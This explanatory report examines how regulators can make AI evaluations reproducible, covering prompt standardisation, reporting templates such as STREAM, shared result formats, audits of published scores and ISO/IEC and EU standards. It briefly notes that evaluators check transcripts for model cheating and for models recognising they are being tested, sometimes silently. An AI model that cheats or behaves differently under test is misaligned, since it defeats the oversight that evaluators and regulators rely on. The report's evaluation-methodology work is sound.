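- the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the method of averaging
- full logs for both the tested model and any grader model, with labels that distinguish trial runs from final ones
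- every setting they tried and dropped, with the reason and the effect on results
- any faults they found and what they did about them

An Inspect log records much of this for a single run, but not why the evaluator replaced one prompt with another. Without that history, a regulator cannot tell how many prompts the evaluator tried.

Debugging continues throughout the run. Evaluators read transcripts, especially of failed attempts, and look for refusals, formatting errors, cheating and signs that the model has recognised the test. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript without such signs does not rule out recognition. When evaluators find a fault, they decide whether to rerun the affected part.

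The glossary describes preregistration as best practice. The evaluator plans the experiments, drafts the report of results and has both approved before it starts work on the model. This would make it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the scores.

A small laboratory may not have the resources for all these steps, and the Network does not say which to do first. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports a later answer from INESIA, France's evaluation institute, which advises evaluators to ask who will use the result and which findings would change that person's decision. They can then run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

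The guidance contains no figures on how closely results agree between laboratories that follow it, though the Network's joint tests provide some evidence about agreement between institutes.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network excludes several kinds of evaluation, and most of them matter for dangerous capabilities:

| Excluded | What a regulator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Agent tests | whether a model can carry out a cyberattack over many steps |
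| Red-teaming and other safeguard tests | whether users can get past the model's refusals |
| Propensity evaluations | how likely the model is to deceive or sabotage |
| Human uplift studies | whether the model helps people do harm more effectively than an internet search does |
| Expert assessments | whether the model can do specialised work at a professional level |

It also leaves out how to build new tests and how to interpret results. It mainly covers question-and-answer tests that are scored automatically, such as a test of knowledge about dangerous viruses. These tests are a small part of dangerous-capability testing. UK AISI's time horizons and its simulated attack exercise both depend on agents, and AISI and CAISI also write their own private tasks. A model's knowledge of virology is only indirect evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

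Many of the Network's practices also suit agent tests, so the gap is narrower than the list suggests. An evaluator can keep the same records and separate tuning tasks from final ones in the same way. For scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability, the Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, an example protocol from METR, and the work of Rabanser, Zhu and their colleagues. AISI reports that the members will focus particularly on agents in their next documents.

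The lack of advice on interpreting results is a bigger problem for regulators. A laboratory could follow every step and report that a model solved 34% of a set of hacking tasks, and the regulator would still not know whether 34% is dangerous. NIST lists how to interpret and act on evaluation results among its open questions.

NIST has begun to fill the gap on human uplift. In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly give some people access to a model, leave others with ordinary resources, and compare how well the two groups do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft about such studies ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI). NIST requested comments on the draft on 24 November 2026 and will accept them until 22 February 2027. The Network recommends *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model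 evaluations*, from the research organisation RAND, for advice on designing these studies. GPAI means general-purpose AI, the term in the EU's AI Act.

Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, helps organisations assess how AI performs in their own work. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building such an assessment from a set of tests and tools (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). A hospital might measure whether an AI system leads to fewer missed diagnoses, while a bank might measure how often staff have to correct its letters. Each would learn something useful about its own system, but the two results wouldn't be comparable. AI 800-2 has almost the opposite aim, as it is meant to make one type of test more consistent wherever people run it. RAND's advice differs from both because it covers uplift studies,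 which measure what people achieve with a model.

Corporate Compliance Insights highlights the TEVV-Athlon draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If a regulator used a benchmark as a pass mark, developers could train for it and raise their scores without making their models safer. NIST's other testing projects include voluntary evaluations on data that developers have not seen (Defense One, 2026). The agency has also outlined a draft for a formal international standard.

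### The same prompt or the best prompt

The Network says evaluators should always score every model by the same criteria and with the same graders, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the grading. But using the same prompt for every model can understate what some of them can do, so the Network lets evaluators decide, according to their objective, how far to standardise prompts and settings.

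An invented example shows how much can depend on that decision. An evaluator gives two models the same tasks with three different prompts:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer only | 62% | 48% |
| Asks for reasoning first | 60% | 57% |
| Includes a detailed worked example | 55% | 71% |
| Average of the three | 59% | 59% |

If the evaluator uses the answer-only prompt for both, model A leads by 14 points. With the best prompt for each, model B leads by 9. On average they are tied. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 65%, model B would need them only if the evaluator had tried the worked example.

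A rule that every laboratory must use the best prompt would not guarantee agreement either, because laboratories could spend different amounts of time searching for it. A laboratory that stopped after the first two prompts would report 62% for A and 57% for B and conclude that A was stronger.

Testing each model with its best prompt better shows what a determined attacker could do. An ordinary shared prompt may be closer to real use when a government office is choosing between two models for staff without special training. A test with a shared prompt is also cheaper and easier for a second party to repeat.

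Regulators could standardise the search for a prompt instead. Every laboratory would get the same tuning tasks, the same budget and a minimum number of prompts to try. It would then test each model's best prompt on tasks not used for tuning. The results would still depend on skill at writing prompts. Developers know their own models best, but they have little reason to look hard for a prompt that would bring them extra obligations. A regulator could ask the developer for its best prompt, have a government institute try to beat it, and use whichever prompt did better on the tuning tasks.

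Scoring every model by the same rule can also favour some models, as HELM's strict rule for MMLU answers does. The evaluator then has to adjust the prompt to suit the model or change the scoring rule for every model.

An evaluator can also measure and report how much a model's scores vary with the prompt. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a statistical method that estimates this variation from a small number of trials by treating prompt templates as test questions. In the example, the method would show that model B is far more sensitive to prompts than model A. A regulator would then know that a low score for B with a single prompt was poor evidence that B was safe.

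## Reporting templates and shared result formats

A regulator can learn from a developer's report that the developer tried only one prompt, but many model reports leave out such details, and each company decides which ones to include. Several groups of researchers have written templates that list what a report should contain. Others have designed common file formats so that computers can compare results from many sources.

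### STREAM's checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a template for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. The eight authors include staff of METR, Stanford University, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They revised their drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The result has 28 criteria in six groups:

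| Group | Criteria | What a report should state, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | the danger the test concerns; an example question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | the number of questions; how well a grader model agrees with human graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | the exact model version; which safeguards were on; prompts and tools |
| Performance | 3 | average or maximum score; uncertainty and number of runs |
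| Baselines | 5 | who the human experts were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | the overall conclusion; what evidence would have changed it; any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so a single test does not have to meet all 28.

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller standard, worth one point. For elicitation, a report meets the minimum if it briefly describes the prompts, the sampling method, the tools and any scaffold. Full credit also requires details such as the temperature, the token limit and how the testers designed the prompts. The individual grades are more informative than the total. A report that meets only the minimum on 20 criteria gets ten points, and so does one that fully meets ten and ignores the other ten, even if it omits the model version.

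STREAM asks the developer to explain, for each test, how to tell whether a score is dangerous, which the Network's guidance does not do. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would have to test further. For full credit, the developer must also report whether the evaluators set the 60% threshold before or after running the test.

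Only information in the model report counts. For example, a developer gets no credit for human scores published in a benchmark's paper unless it repeats them in the model report. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can share it with an independent body, such as a government institute, and lose no credit if that body confirms what it saw.

McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page form for developers to fill in. When they wrote sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They warn that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test even from a very detailed report, because the model version, scaffold or questions may be private.

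STREAM covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology. It gives some preliminary advice on human uplift studies, but says its criteria are not sufficient for those studies or for red-teaming. It also says the template should be relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. No extended version appears to have come out since, so STREAM does not yet cover the hacking tests that UK AISI and CAISI run.

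### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were published before STREAM and were among the most detailed reports available at the time.

Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. The reporting on any single test met far fewer. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. For the best-documented test in each report, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 criteria and Google's met 5 of 19.

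Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a form of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Google gave confidence intervals for its result but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

Google's results were hard to interpret without human scores. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed that the new model was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from three other papers and found that Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect for VCT because the experts had taken a harder version.

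OpenAI's VCT result shows why the version matters. The company used multiple-choice questions with one correct option each, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended method, which requires a model to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but the easier version may no longer have measured the difference between them. OpenAI could not have flagged the difference in versions at the time because SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. OpenAI did clearly explain a similar change to ProtocolQA.

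None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The lack of an example question matters most for private tests. Anthropic's report describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers cannot tell whether a model needed to recall facts or plan a procedure. Developers may fear that a published question would help attackers or leak into training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out the dangerous parts, and that publishing one question creates far less risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark.

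Scoring a report involves judgement too. Two analysts independently graded most of the tests, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements, sometimes by majority vote. Only one analyst did the first round of grading for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The authors, who had also helped write STREAM, sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them. They acknowledge that other people might grade the same reports differently. Before attaching consequences to STREAM grades, a regulator would need to measure how often independent graders agree.

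No one appears to have published a later scoring of model reports against STREAM, so the 2025 results are weak evidence of how the leading companies report their tests now. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

### Other templates and registration in advance

STREAM is detailed but covers only a narrow set of tests. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of all of a model's main results. The proposal is based on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting. The card lists the languages and types of input tested, and gives the metric and prompting method beside each score. It has separate sections for safety tests and for risk assessments by third parties. The paper also recommends that developers publish a procedure for challenging their claims, with a named team and a timetable for replies.

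A short card can make gaps easy to see. Dhar and colleagues filled one in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from China. The card lists 63 languages and 11 capability benchmarks, but six of the 11 scores have no stated metric, and the sections on safety tests and third-party assessments are empty.

Bordes and colleagues proposed Eval Factsheets in 2025 to document an evaluation's method. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues argue that such a form solves only some of the problems because people can fill it in after the evaluation. They write that it can then "wash questionable practices a posteriori" and give a false sense of quality.

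PREP-Eval is a protocol for the whole evaluation. The evaluator sets goals, designs the test, writes a plan and registers it before running anything. The plan can change, but the final report has to record each change and the reason. Carro and colleagues, two of whom work at the EU's AI Office, borrowed the idea of registering plans in advance from medicine, where regulators in most countries require drug companies to register their methods and analysis before a trial.

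Registration addresses selective reporting, which STREAM largely misses. Suppose a developer runs five tests of biological knowledge and publishes only the three on which its model looks safe. Most of STREAM's criteria apply to each published test separately, so all three could earn full marks. A reader with the registered plan would see that two tests were missing.

| Template | What it documents | What it adds |
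|---|---|---|
| STREAM | chemical and biological benchmarks in a model report | scores that would rule a danger in or out; disagreements over the results |
| EvalCards | a model's main results, in brief | languages tested; a procedure for challenging claims |
| Eval Factsheets | the method of an evaluation | a standard description of the method |
| PREP-Eval | an evaluation from goals to report | a plan registered before testing; reasons for any changes |

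Government institutes have also listed the minimum that an evaluation report should contain. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by its Canadian member, recommends that evaluators state their purpose, method, model settings and limitations, much as the other templates do, and disclose any conflict of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals in almost every report.

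### Every Eval Ever: a shared file format

People write model reports for other people to read, and a computer cannot easily extract and compare the results. Batzner and colleagues designed the Every Eval Ever format so that results from papers, public rankings and test software could go into one database. Each run gets a record with up to five blocks of fields:

- **Source:** who produced the result, and whether the record comes from a publication or directly from a run
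- **Model:** the model's name and the service or software that ran it
- **Configuration:** settings such as temperature and number of samples
- **Results:** the score, the metric, its range, whether a lower score is better, and any measure of uncertainty
- **Individual answers:** an optional companion file with prompts, outputs and scores, including tool calls for agents

A simplified record for the lower of the two well-known LLaMA-65B scores on MMLU could look like this:

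| Block | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | type of source | documentation |
| Source | evaluator's relationship to developer | third party |
| Model | name | meta/llama-65b |
| Model | inference platform | *unknown* |
| Configuration | temperature | *left out* |
| Results | metric | accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Results | score | 0.488 |
| Results | uncertainty | *left out* |
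| Additional details | harness | EleutherAI, early 2023 version |
| Individual answers | companion file | *none* |

The record for HELM's score of 0.637 would differ in two entries, the score and the harness. Anyone comparing the two records could see where to start looking for the cause, which Hugging Face had to investigate to find. The database keeps both results because each is a valid record of a run. Contributors cannot overwrite an accepted record, and corrections appear as separate, visible steps.

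Few evaluators would retype old results into a new format, so Batzner and colleagues wrote converters that automatically translate logs from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness, including individual answers where the logs contain them. Volunteers have added converters for public rankings. A validation program checks that each record has the required fields and the right data types, but it cannot check whether the score is correct.

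The format requires very few fields. If a contributor does not know the temperature, the record leaves it out instead of filling in a default value that may be wrong. A stricter format would have excluded most of the existing results, as these average completion rates across the 31 source formats suggest:

| Field | Average share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| model name | 100% |
| link to the source or data | 96% |
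| metric | 77% |
| number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| inference platform | 27% |
| temperature | 23% |
| maximum tokens | 23% |

The figure for the inference platform weights each source format equally, so it is much higher than the share of all records that include the platform, which is 2%. The 2% is the better estimate of how likely a randomly chosen result in the database is to include it.

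The database is large because it accepts incomplete records. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts it at about 230,000 results and estimates that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000, excluding agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs. The shared format also lets researchers compare results that the original sources published separately. On CocoaBench, for example, two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy, but one was cheaper and faster.

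The disadvantage is that a developer can keep withholding its settings and still have its score in the database. Batzner and colleagues accept that the format's value depends on what laboratories choose to contribute. A regulator could use the same format but require more of the fields in results submitted to it. It would also need to check how well the format suits the tests it cares about, since coverage is strongest for text-based tests of single models.

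### The Evaluation Cards audit

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used this database to measure how well people report their results. The project, which is separate from the similarly named EvalCards, combines test results from Every Eval Ever, model details from public catalogues, and benchmark descriptions that a language model compiles from papers and web pages.

The same model or benchmark often has several names, so software first matches these names. It then traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark and the metric used. For example, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 reported for "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, as published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. This keeps results separate when they share a benchmark's name but cover different questions.

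The audit covered 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. Grouping the results gave 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, of which 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, these settings were the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. Agent tests also needed the harness, the plan for the run and its limits, but the plan and limits were missing for all of them.

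Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both developers and third parties had published results, third parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while developers reported none.

These figures cover only what reached the database, and a developer may have stated its temperature setting in an appendix that the collection software missed. Some tests also do not need these settings. When a harness compares the probabilities of fixed answers, as EleutherAI's did for MMLU, the model writes no text, so temperature and maximum length do not apply. The 96.5% may therefore overstate how many evaluators left out something important. The gaps are still a serious problem for a regulator that wants to repeat a published test, because it would have to find the missing details elsewhere, if they were recorded at all.

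The descriptions of the benchmarks were also incomplete. Ghosh and colleagues looked for 28 fields, including the benchmark's purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them, about three fields. PREP-Eval calls for registering a plan in advance, but none of the benchmarks had a link to such a plan.

Most published results also can't be checked against another party's, because 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Agent benchmarks were more likely than safety benchmarks to have results only from the developer (15.1% versus 0.8%). The low figure for safety benchmarks is encouraging, but many tests of dangerous capabilities are agent tests, so the higher figure may be more relevant to them.

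### How often published scores disagree

Ghosh and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with results from several parties, but in 51.9% of the groups in which several organisations had reported a metric.

The figures have different denominators. The first is a share of about 900 pairs, of which roughly 65 had a large disagreement. The second is a share of 181 groups, of which 94 had one. More groups than pairs can have a large disagreement because one benchmark may have several metrics.

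The gap probably arises because most of the 900 pairs contain no comparable scores. If one party reports a model's accuracy on algebra questions and another reports its accuracy on geometry questions, the pair has two sources whose scores cannot conflict. Each of the 181 groups presumably belongs to one pair, so more than 700 pairs would have no such group but would still lower the first figure. The 51.9% is therefore closer to how often two organisations disagree when they report the same thing, which is what a regulator wants to know.

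Even so, it does not measure how often two laboratories would disagree if they followed the same protocol. The organisations may have used different prompts, token limits or model versions, and usually did not publish enough to tell. They also chose which models and benchmarks to test, so the 181 groups are not a random sample.

The threshold itself is crude. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling variation. Suppose two laboratories run the same test in exactly the same way, on a model with an even chance of answering each question correctly. Chance alone would produce gaps of more than five percentage points at these rates:

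| Questions in the benchmark | Share of comparisons more than five points apart |
|---|---|
| 30 | 70% |
| 200 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | almost none |

On a 30-question mathematics competition, the audit would usually report a disagreement between two laboratories that had followed the same procedure. On a 10,000-question benchmark, it would miss a three-point gap, even though chance would almost never produce one that large.

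A better rule would flag a gap only when it was more than about twice its standard error. In this example, the threshold would be about 10 points with 200 questions and one run each, and about 1.4 points with 10,000 questions. To apply the rule, an auditor needs the number of questions and runs behind each score. Many records lack this information, so evaluators could make the comparison more reliable by publishing it with their scores.

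### Complete forms and weak tests

A developer can complete every part of a template after running a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues agree that a report on highly flawed tests could satisfy STREAM, and they warn against using the template directly to judge whether a model is safe. But they argue that a full report gives outsiders the information to find the flaws. The VCT case supports this argument, because OpenAI had named the version it used and others could therefore work out why o3 and o1 had the same score.

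STREAM's questions are also meant to be hard to answer with empty statements. For example, it asks whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer made the test. This helps, but a developer can still get full credit on some criteria without doing the work. One criterion asks whether the evaluators repeated the test under different conditions, such as with other tools or safeguards, and a developer that did not can get full credit by explaining why. That makes sense for a measure of openness, since the reader learns that nobody ran the extra tests. But a regulator that ranked developers by their total scores would give the same credit for explaining the omission as for running the tests.

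Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem by giving no grades or pass marks. Their website lists missing information, such as how the testers prompted the model, in technical terms for researchers and in plain language for officials. Readers must decide how much each gap matters. The AAIMES Network post likewise recommends keeping templates flexible, because overly rigid ones risk "encouraging gaming".

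Registering the plan, as Carro and colleagues propose, does not ensure that the test is suitable. A developer could also try several tests privately and register only the one it expected its model to do well on. A regulator could reduce that risk by choosing the tests itself, or by asking for records of all earlier runs.

A completed template does not show whether its entries are true. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a reason for more openness about AI testing, but a company willing to rig a test could also fill in a convincing form about it. Someone would have to examine the original logs or run the test again to detect the false entries.

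Templates can still help a regulator decide where to direct that effort. The regulator could return incomplete reports to the developer, have specialists read the complete ones, and then rerun the tests on which the developer's safety conclusion most depends. STREAM makes those tests easier to identify because developers have to say when a test is not central to their assessment.

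## ISO/IEC and European standards for AI testing

A formal standard needs the votes of national standards bodies, and some laws give legal advantages to firms that follow one. Anyone can publish a reporting template or testing guide, and companies are free to ignore it. The main international work on AI testing is the ISO/IEC 42119 series, while a European committee writes standards to support the AI Act. Neither effort has yet produced a document detailed enough for two laboratories to run the same test on an advanced language model.

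### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee for information technology, and its subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. SC 42's members are national bodies such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Each country has one vote, according to Diab's *AI Overview*.

A project begins when a member proposes it and enough others agree to take part. A working group of experts then writes drafts and revises them in response to members' comments. When the text seems ready, the members vote on a final draft, which can still go back to the committee.

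The four parts of the 42119 series that matter most here are all technical specifications. ISO and IEC use this type of document for subjects that are still changing, or on which members do not yet agree enough for a full International Standard. A full standard goes to all the national members of ISO and IEC for a vote. A technical specification needs the approval of two-thirds of the committee members that vote, and the committee reviews it within three years. Both can contain requirements, while a technical report only gives information.

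Even a technical specification can take years. ISO/IEC (2022) recorded the proposal for what is now *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* on 15 July 2022, under the number TS 17847. It registered the project on 10 November, 20 days before ChatGPT came out. National bodies voted on a final draft between 18 July and 12 September 2025, but the draft went back to the committee in October. A second final draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026. ISO/IEC does not appear to have published the specification since.

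Drafting took up most of this time. The first vote on a final draft began three years after the proposal and lasted eight weeks.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | overview of testing AI systems | published November 2025 |
| 3 | verification and validation | second final draft, February 2026 |
| 7 | red-teaming | early preparation |
| 8 | generative AI that takes in and produces text | early preparation |

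### What a tester following Part 2 would do

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies an older series of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers must follow the test processes in 29119-2 and document their work according to 29119-3. Much of the rest explains how to do this for an AI system.

The approach starts from risk, which the document defines as the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity. Suppose a bank is testing a customer-service chatbot that uses a language model. Its testers would:

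1. identify the people with a stake in the result, such as customers and branch staff
2. list what could go wrong, for example the chatbot inventing a fee or revealing another customer's balance
3. estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and rank them
4. choose tests for the problems that testing can address, and other measures for the rest, such as having staff approve refunds
5. run the tests and record the plan and results
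6. repeat the initial model tests from time to time after release

Software testers usually work upwards from small pieces of code to the whole product. Part 2 adds two levels for AI, data quality testing and model testing. In the bank's case, the levels could look like this:

| Level | What the bank might check |
|---|---|
| Unit | the code that looks up a balance returns the right figure |
| Data quality (added for AI) | the training examples are accurate and cover all kinds of customer |
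| Model (added for AI) | the model answers questions about fees correctly |
| Integration | the model passes the right account number to the look-up code |
| System | the complete chatbot copes with a long conversation |
| Acceptance | staff and customers find it fit for use |

Recording the level would show readers whether a laboratory tested the model alone or the commercial product with its safeguards.

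However, the standards leave open most of the choices that make scores differ. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, ISO/IEC's proposal for a document on generative AI, acknowledges that Parts 2 and 3 give high-level guidance for any type of AI and nothing specific to systems that answer prompts with text. UK AISI tested one model with small and large token budgets and got very different results, but both tests could comply with Part 2.

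Two laboratories may diverge even earlier, when they rank the risks. If one considers cyberattacks likely and the other does not, they will run different tests, and each will have a documented reason for its choice.

Part 2 is also poorly suited to testing for dangerous capabilities. Its model tests check that a model performs acceptably "within the intended context of use", but an attacker uses a model in ways its developer did not intend. A tester can still list misuse as a risk, but must then find out the most the model can do rather than check it against a specification. Outside evaluators also usually cannot test the quality of the training data, because developers of leading models rarely share it.

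### Part 3 and formal proof

Verification means confirming that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation means confirming that it meets the needs of a particular use. ISO/IEC's final draft of *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025) covers three ways to verify and validate AI systems: formal methods, simulation and evaluation.

Formal methods can prove that a system has a certain property. The draft gives the example of a program that labels pictures. If it recognises a dog in a reference picture, it should also recognise the dog when the picture is slightly lighter or darker. The tester writes three statements as mathematical constraints: α says that the input is such a picture, φ describes the neural network's calculations, and β says that the output is "dog". A solver then looks for a case that satisfies

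α and φ and not β

Any such case is a picture the program gets wrong. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for every picture covered by α, including those nobody has tried.

A correct proof gives every laboratory the same answer, so it avoids the disagreements that affect ordinary tests. But the calculations become impractical for large networks, a limitation noted in the draft. It is also hard to see how anyone could write "does not help with a cyberattack" as a constraint on a language model's output.

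Simulation suits systems such as self-driving cars because testers can expose them to rare and dangerous situations without risk to anyone. The draft has about seven pages on formal methods but only about one on evaluation, the method closest to the tests that regulators use for language models. It also has short annexes on benchmarking, explaining a model's decisions, and checking whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

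### Red-teaming and generative AI

The planned Part 7 will give guidance on red-teaming for all types of AI. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025), it will cover how to plan an exercise, choose lines of attack and report the findings. This guidance could make reports easier to compare, but two teams following the same plan might still find different weaknesses because results would depend on the testers' skill.

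Part 8 is the most relevant to reproducibility. Singapore proposed it, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. SC 42 was due to discuss it at a Singapore meeting in April 2026, with more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attending. ISO/IEC reports that a working group has prepared a draft.

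The proposal's stated purpose is to make assessments consistent and reproducible so that people can compare the results. It cites Inspect, Moonshot and the Network's early joint tests as existing practice. Yet it rules out quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts.

If a document sets no minimum number of test prompts, two laboratories could both follow it and reach different findings. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of a certain kind of prompt. A laboratory that tries 50 such prompts has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful answers, and might then report that it had found no problem. A laboratory that tries 2,000 would expect to see about 40 harmful answers.

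The scope is also limited to systems that take in and produce text, so tests of agents would need further rules.

### Measures and quality characteristics

ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into classes. If 50 of 1,000 medical scans show a tumour, a system that labels every scan healthy is 95% accurate but finds no tumours. Measures such as recall, the share of tumours found, reveal this failure. If two laboratories use the same definitions, they at least calculate the same quantity. But to score a language model's free-text answers, they must first agree on which answers are correct.

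ISO/IEC 25059 lists qualities that an AI system may need, such as robustness, transparency and the user's ability to control it. Testers following Part 2 can use the list as a checklist for finding risks, but it does not specify how robust a system must be. A technical report, TR 42106, reviews methods for benchmarking these qualities. ISO/IEC describes the report as foundational guidance.

### European harmonised standards

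CEN and CENELEC, Europe's counterparts to ISO and IEC, write standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission requests the standards and JTC 21 drafts them. During the public enquiry on each draft, anyone with a stake in it from a member country can comment without belonging to the national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

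A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission first checks that the text accurately reflects the Act. After citation, authorities presume that a firm following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to reach this point. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). No other AI Act standard appears to have followed.

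A quality management system consists of the responsibilities, procedures and records a company uses to control its work. It can ensure that someone plans the tests and keeps the results, but two companies' tests could still give different scores.

The standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed them up (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that these included skipping some stages and giving the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. At the time, the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, two months before the first citation of a standard. The EU has since amended the AI Act, which will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament Research,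 *AI Act*, 2025).

None of JTC 21's harmonised standards appears to cover the evaluation of general-purpose models. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes the standards as a way to comply with the requirements for high-risk AI systems. If a high-risk system, such as a program that screens job applicants, uses a general-purpose model, the standards will apply to the system, while the model's developer has separate duties under the Act. Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet those duties until a harmonised standard for them exists.

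The part of the AI Act that depends most on tests of dangerous capabilities has no formal testing standard. Paskov and colleagues proposed a European taskforce to write such standards in 2024. For now, the AI Office has to judge each developer's methods case by case, using the Code and guidance from NIST, the Network and others.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST's "zero drafts" project aims to shorten the slowest stage of making a standard. NIST collects ideas from companies, researchers and the public, writes a first text and offers it to standards bodies as a starting point for a formal standard. NIST AI 800-2, by contrast, is a document that evaluators can use directly. One zero draft covers AI testing and evaluation, and NIST asked for comments on its outline in 2025.

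If SC 42 had started Part 3 from a good zero draft, it might have saved much of the three years of drafting. But national bodies would still have had to comment, vote and settle their disagreements. A text written mainly with American contributors might meet more objections abroad, unless other countries took part early.

The outline has parts on concepts, governance and documentation. In its comment, Hugging Face praises NIST for not prescribing particular methods in a fast-changing field. It also asks for more rigour about measurement, including:

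- checks that a test gives consistent results when someone repeats it
- accepted thresholds for reliability, with confidence intervals and measures of agreement between graders
- ways to detect test questions that have leaked, and rules for retiring benchmarks that have become too easy
- results that both people and computers can read

These requests conflict, because a reliability threshold is itself prescriptive. A standard could avoid this by specifying how precise a result must be and letting testers choose how to achieve that precision.

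Hugging Face cites findings that about 3% of benchmark questions can be retrieved from public sources, and that performance drops by 15% without this leakage. The drop presumably applies only to the affected questions, because leaving out 3% of a benchmark cannot change the overall score by 15 points. A 15-point drop on those questions would lower the overall score by about half a point, which is too small to explain most disagreements between laboratories, although leakage may be far worse on individual benchmarks.

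### Criticisms and replies

The easiest criticism of European standard-setting to support is that it is slow. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a European standard takes six years on average and that the Commission wants to cut this to four. Under its October 2026 proposal, the Commission would set clearer deadlines, let firms use interim texts to help show that they comply, and clarify when it can use "common specifications" as a fallback. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

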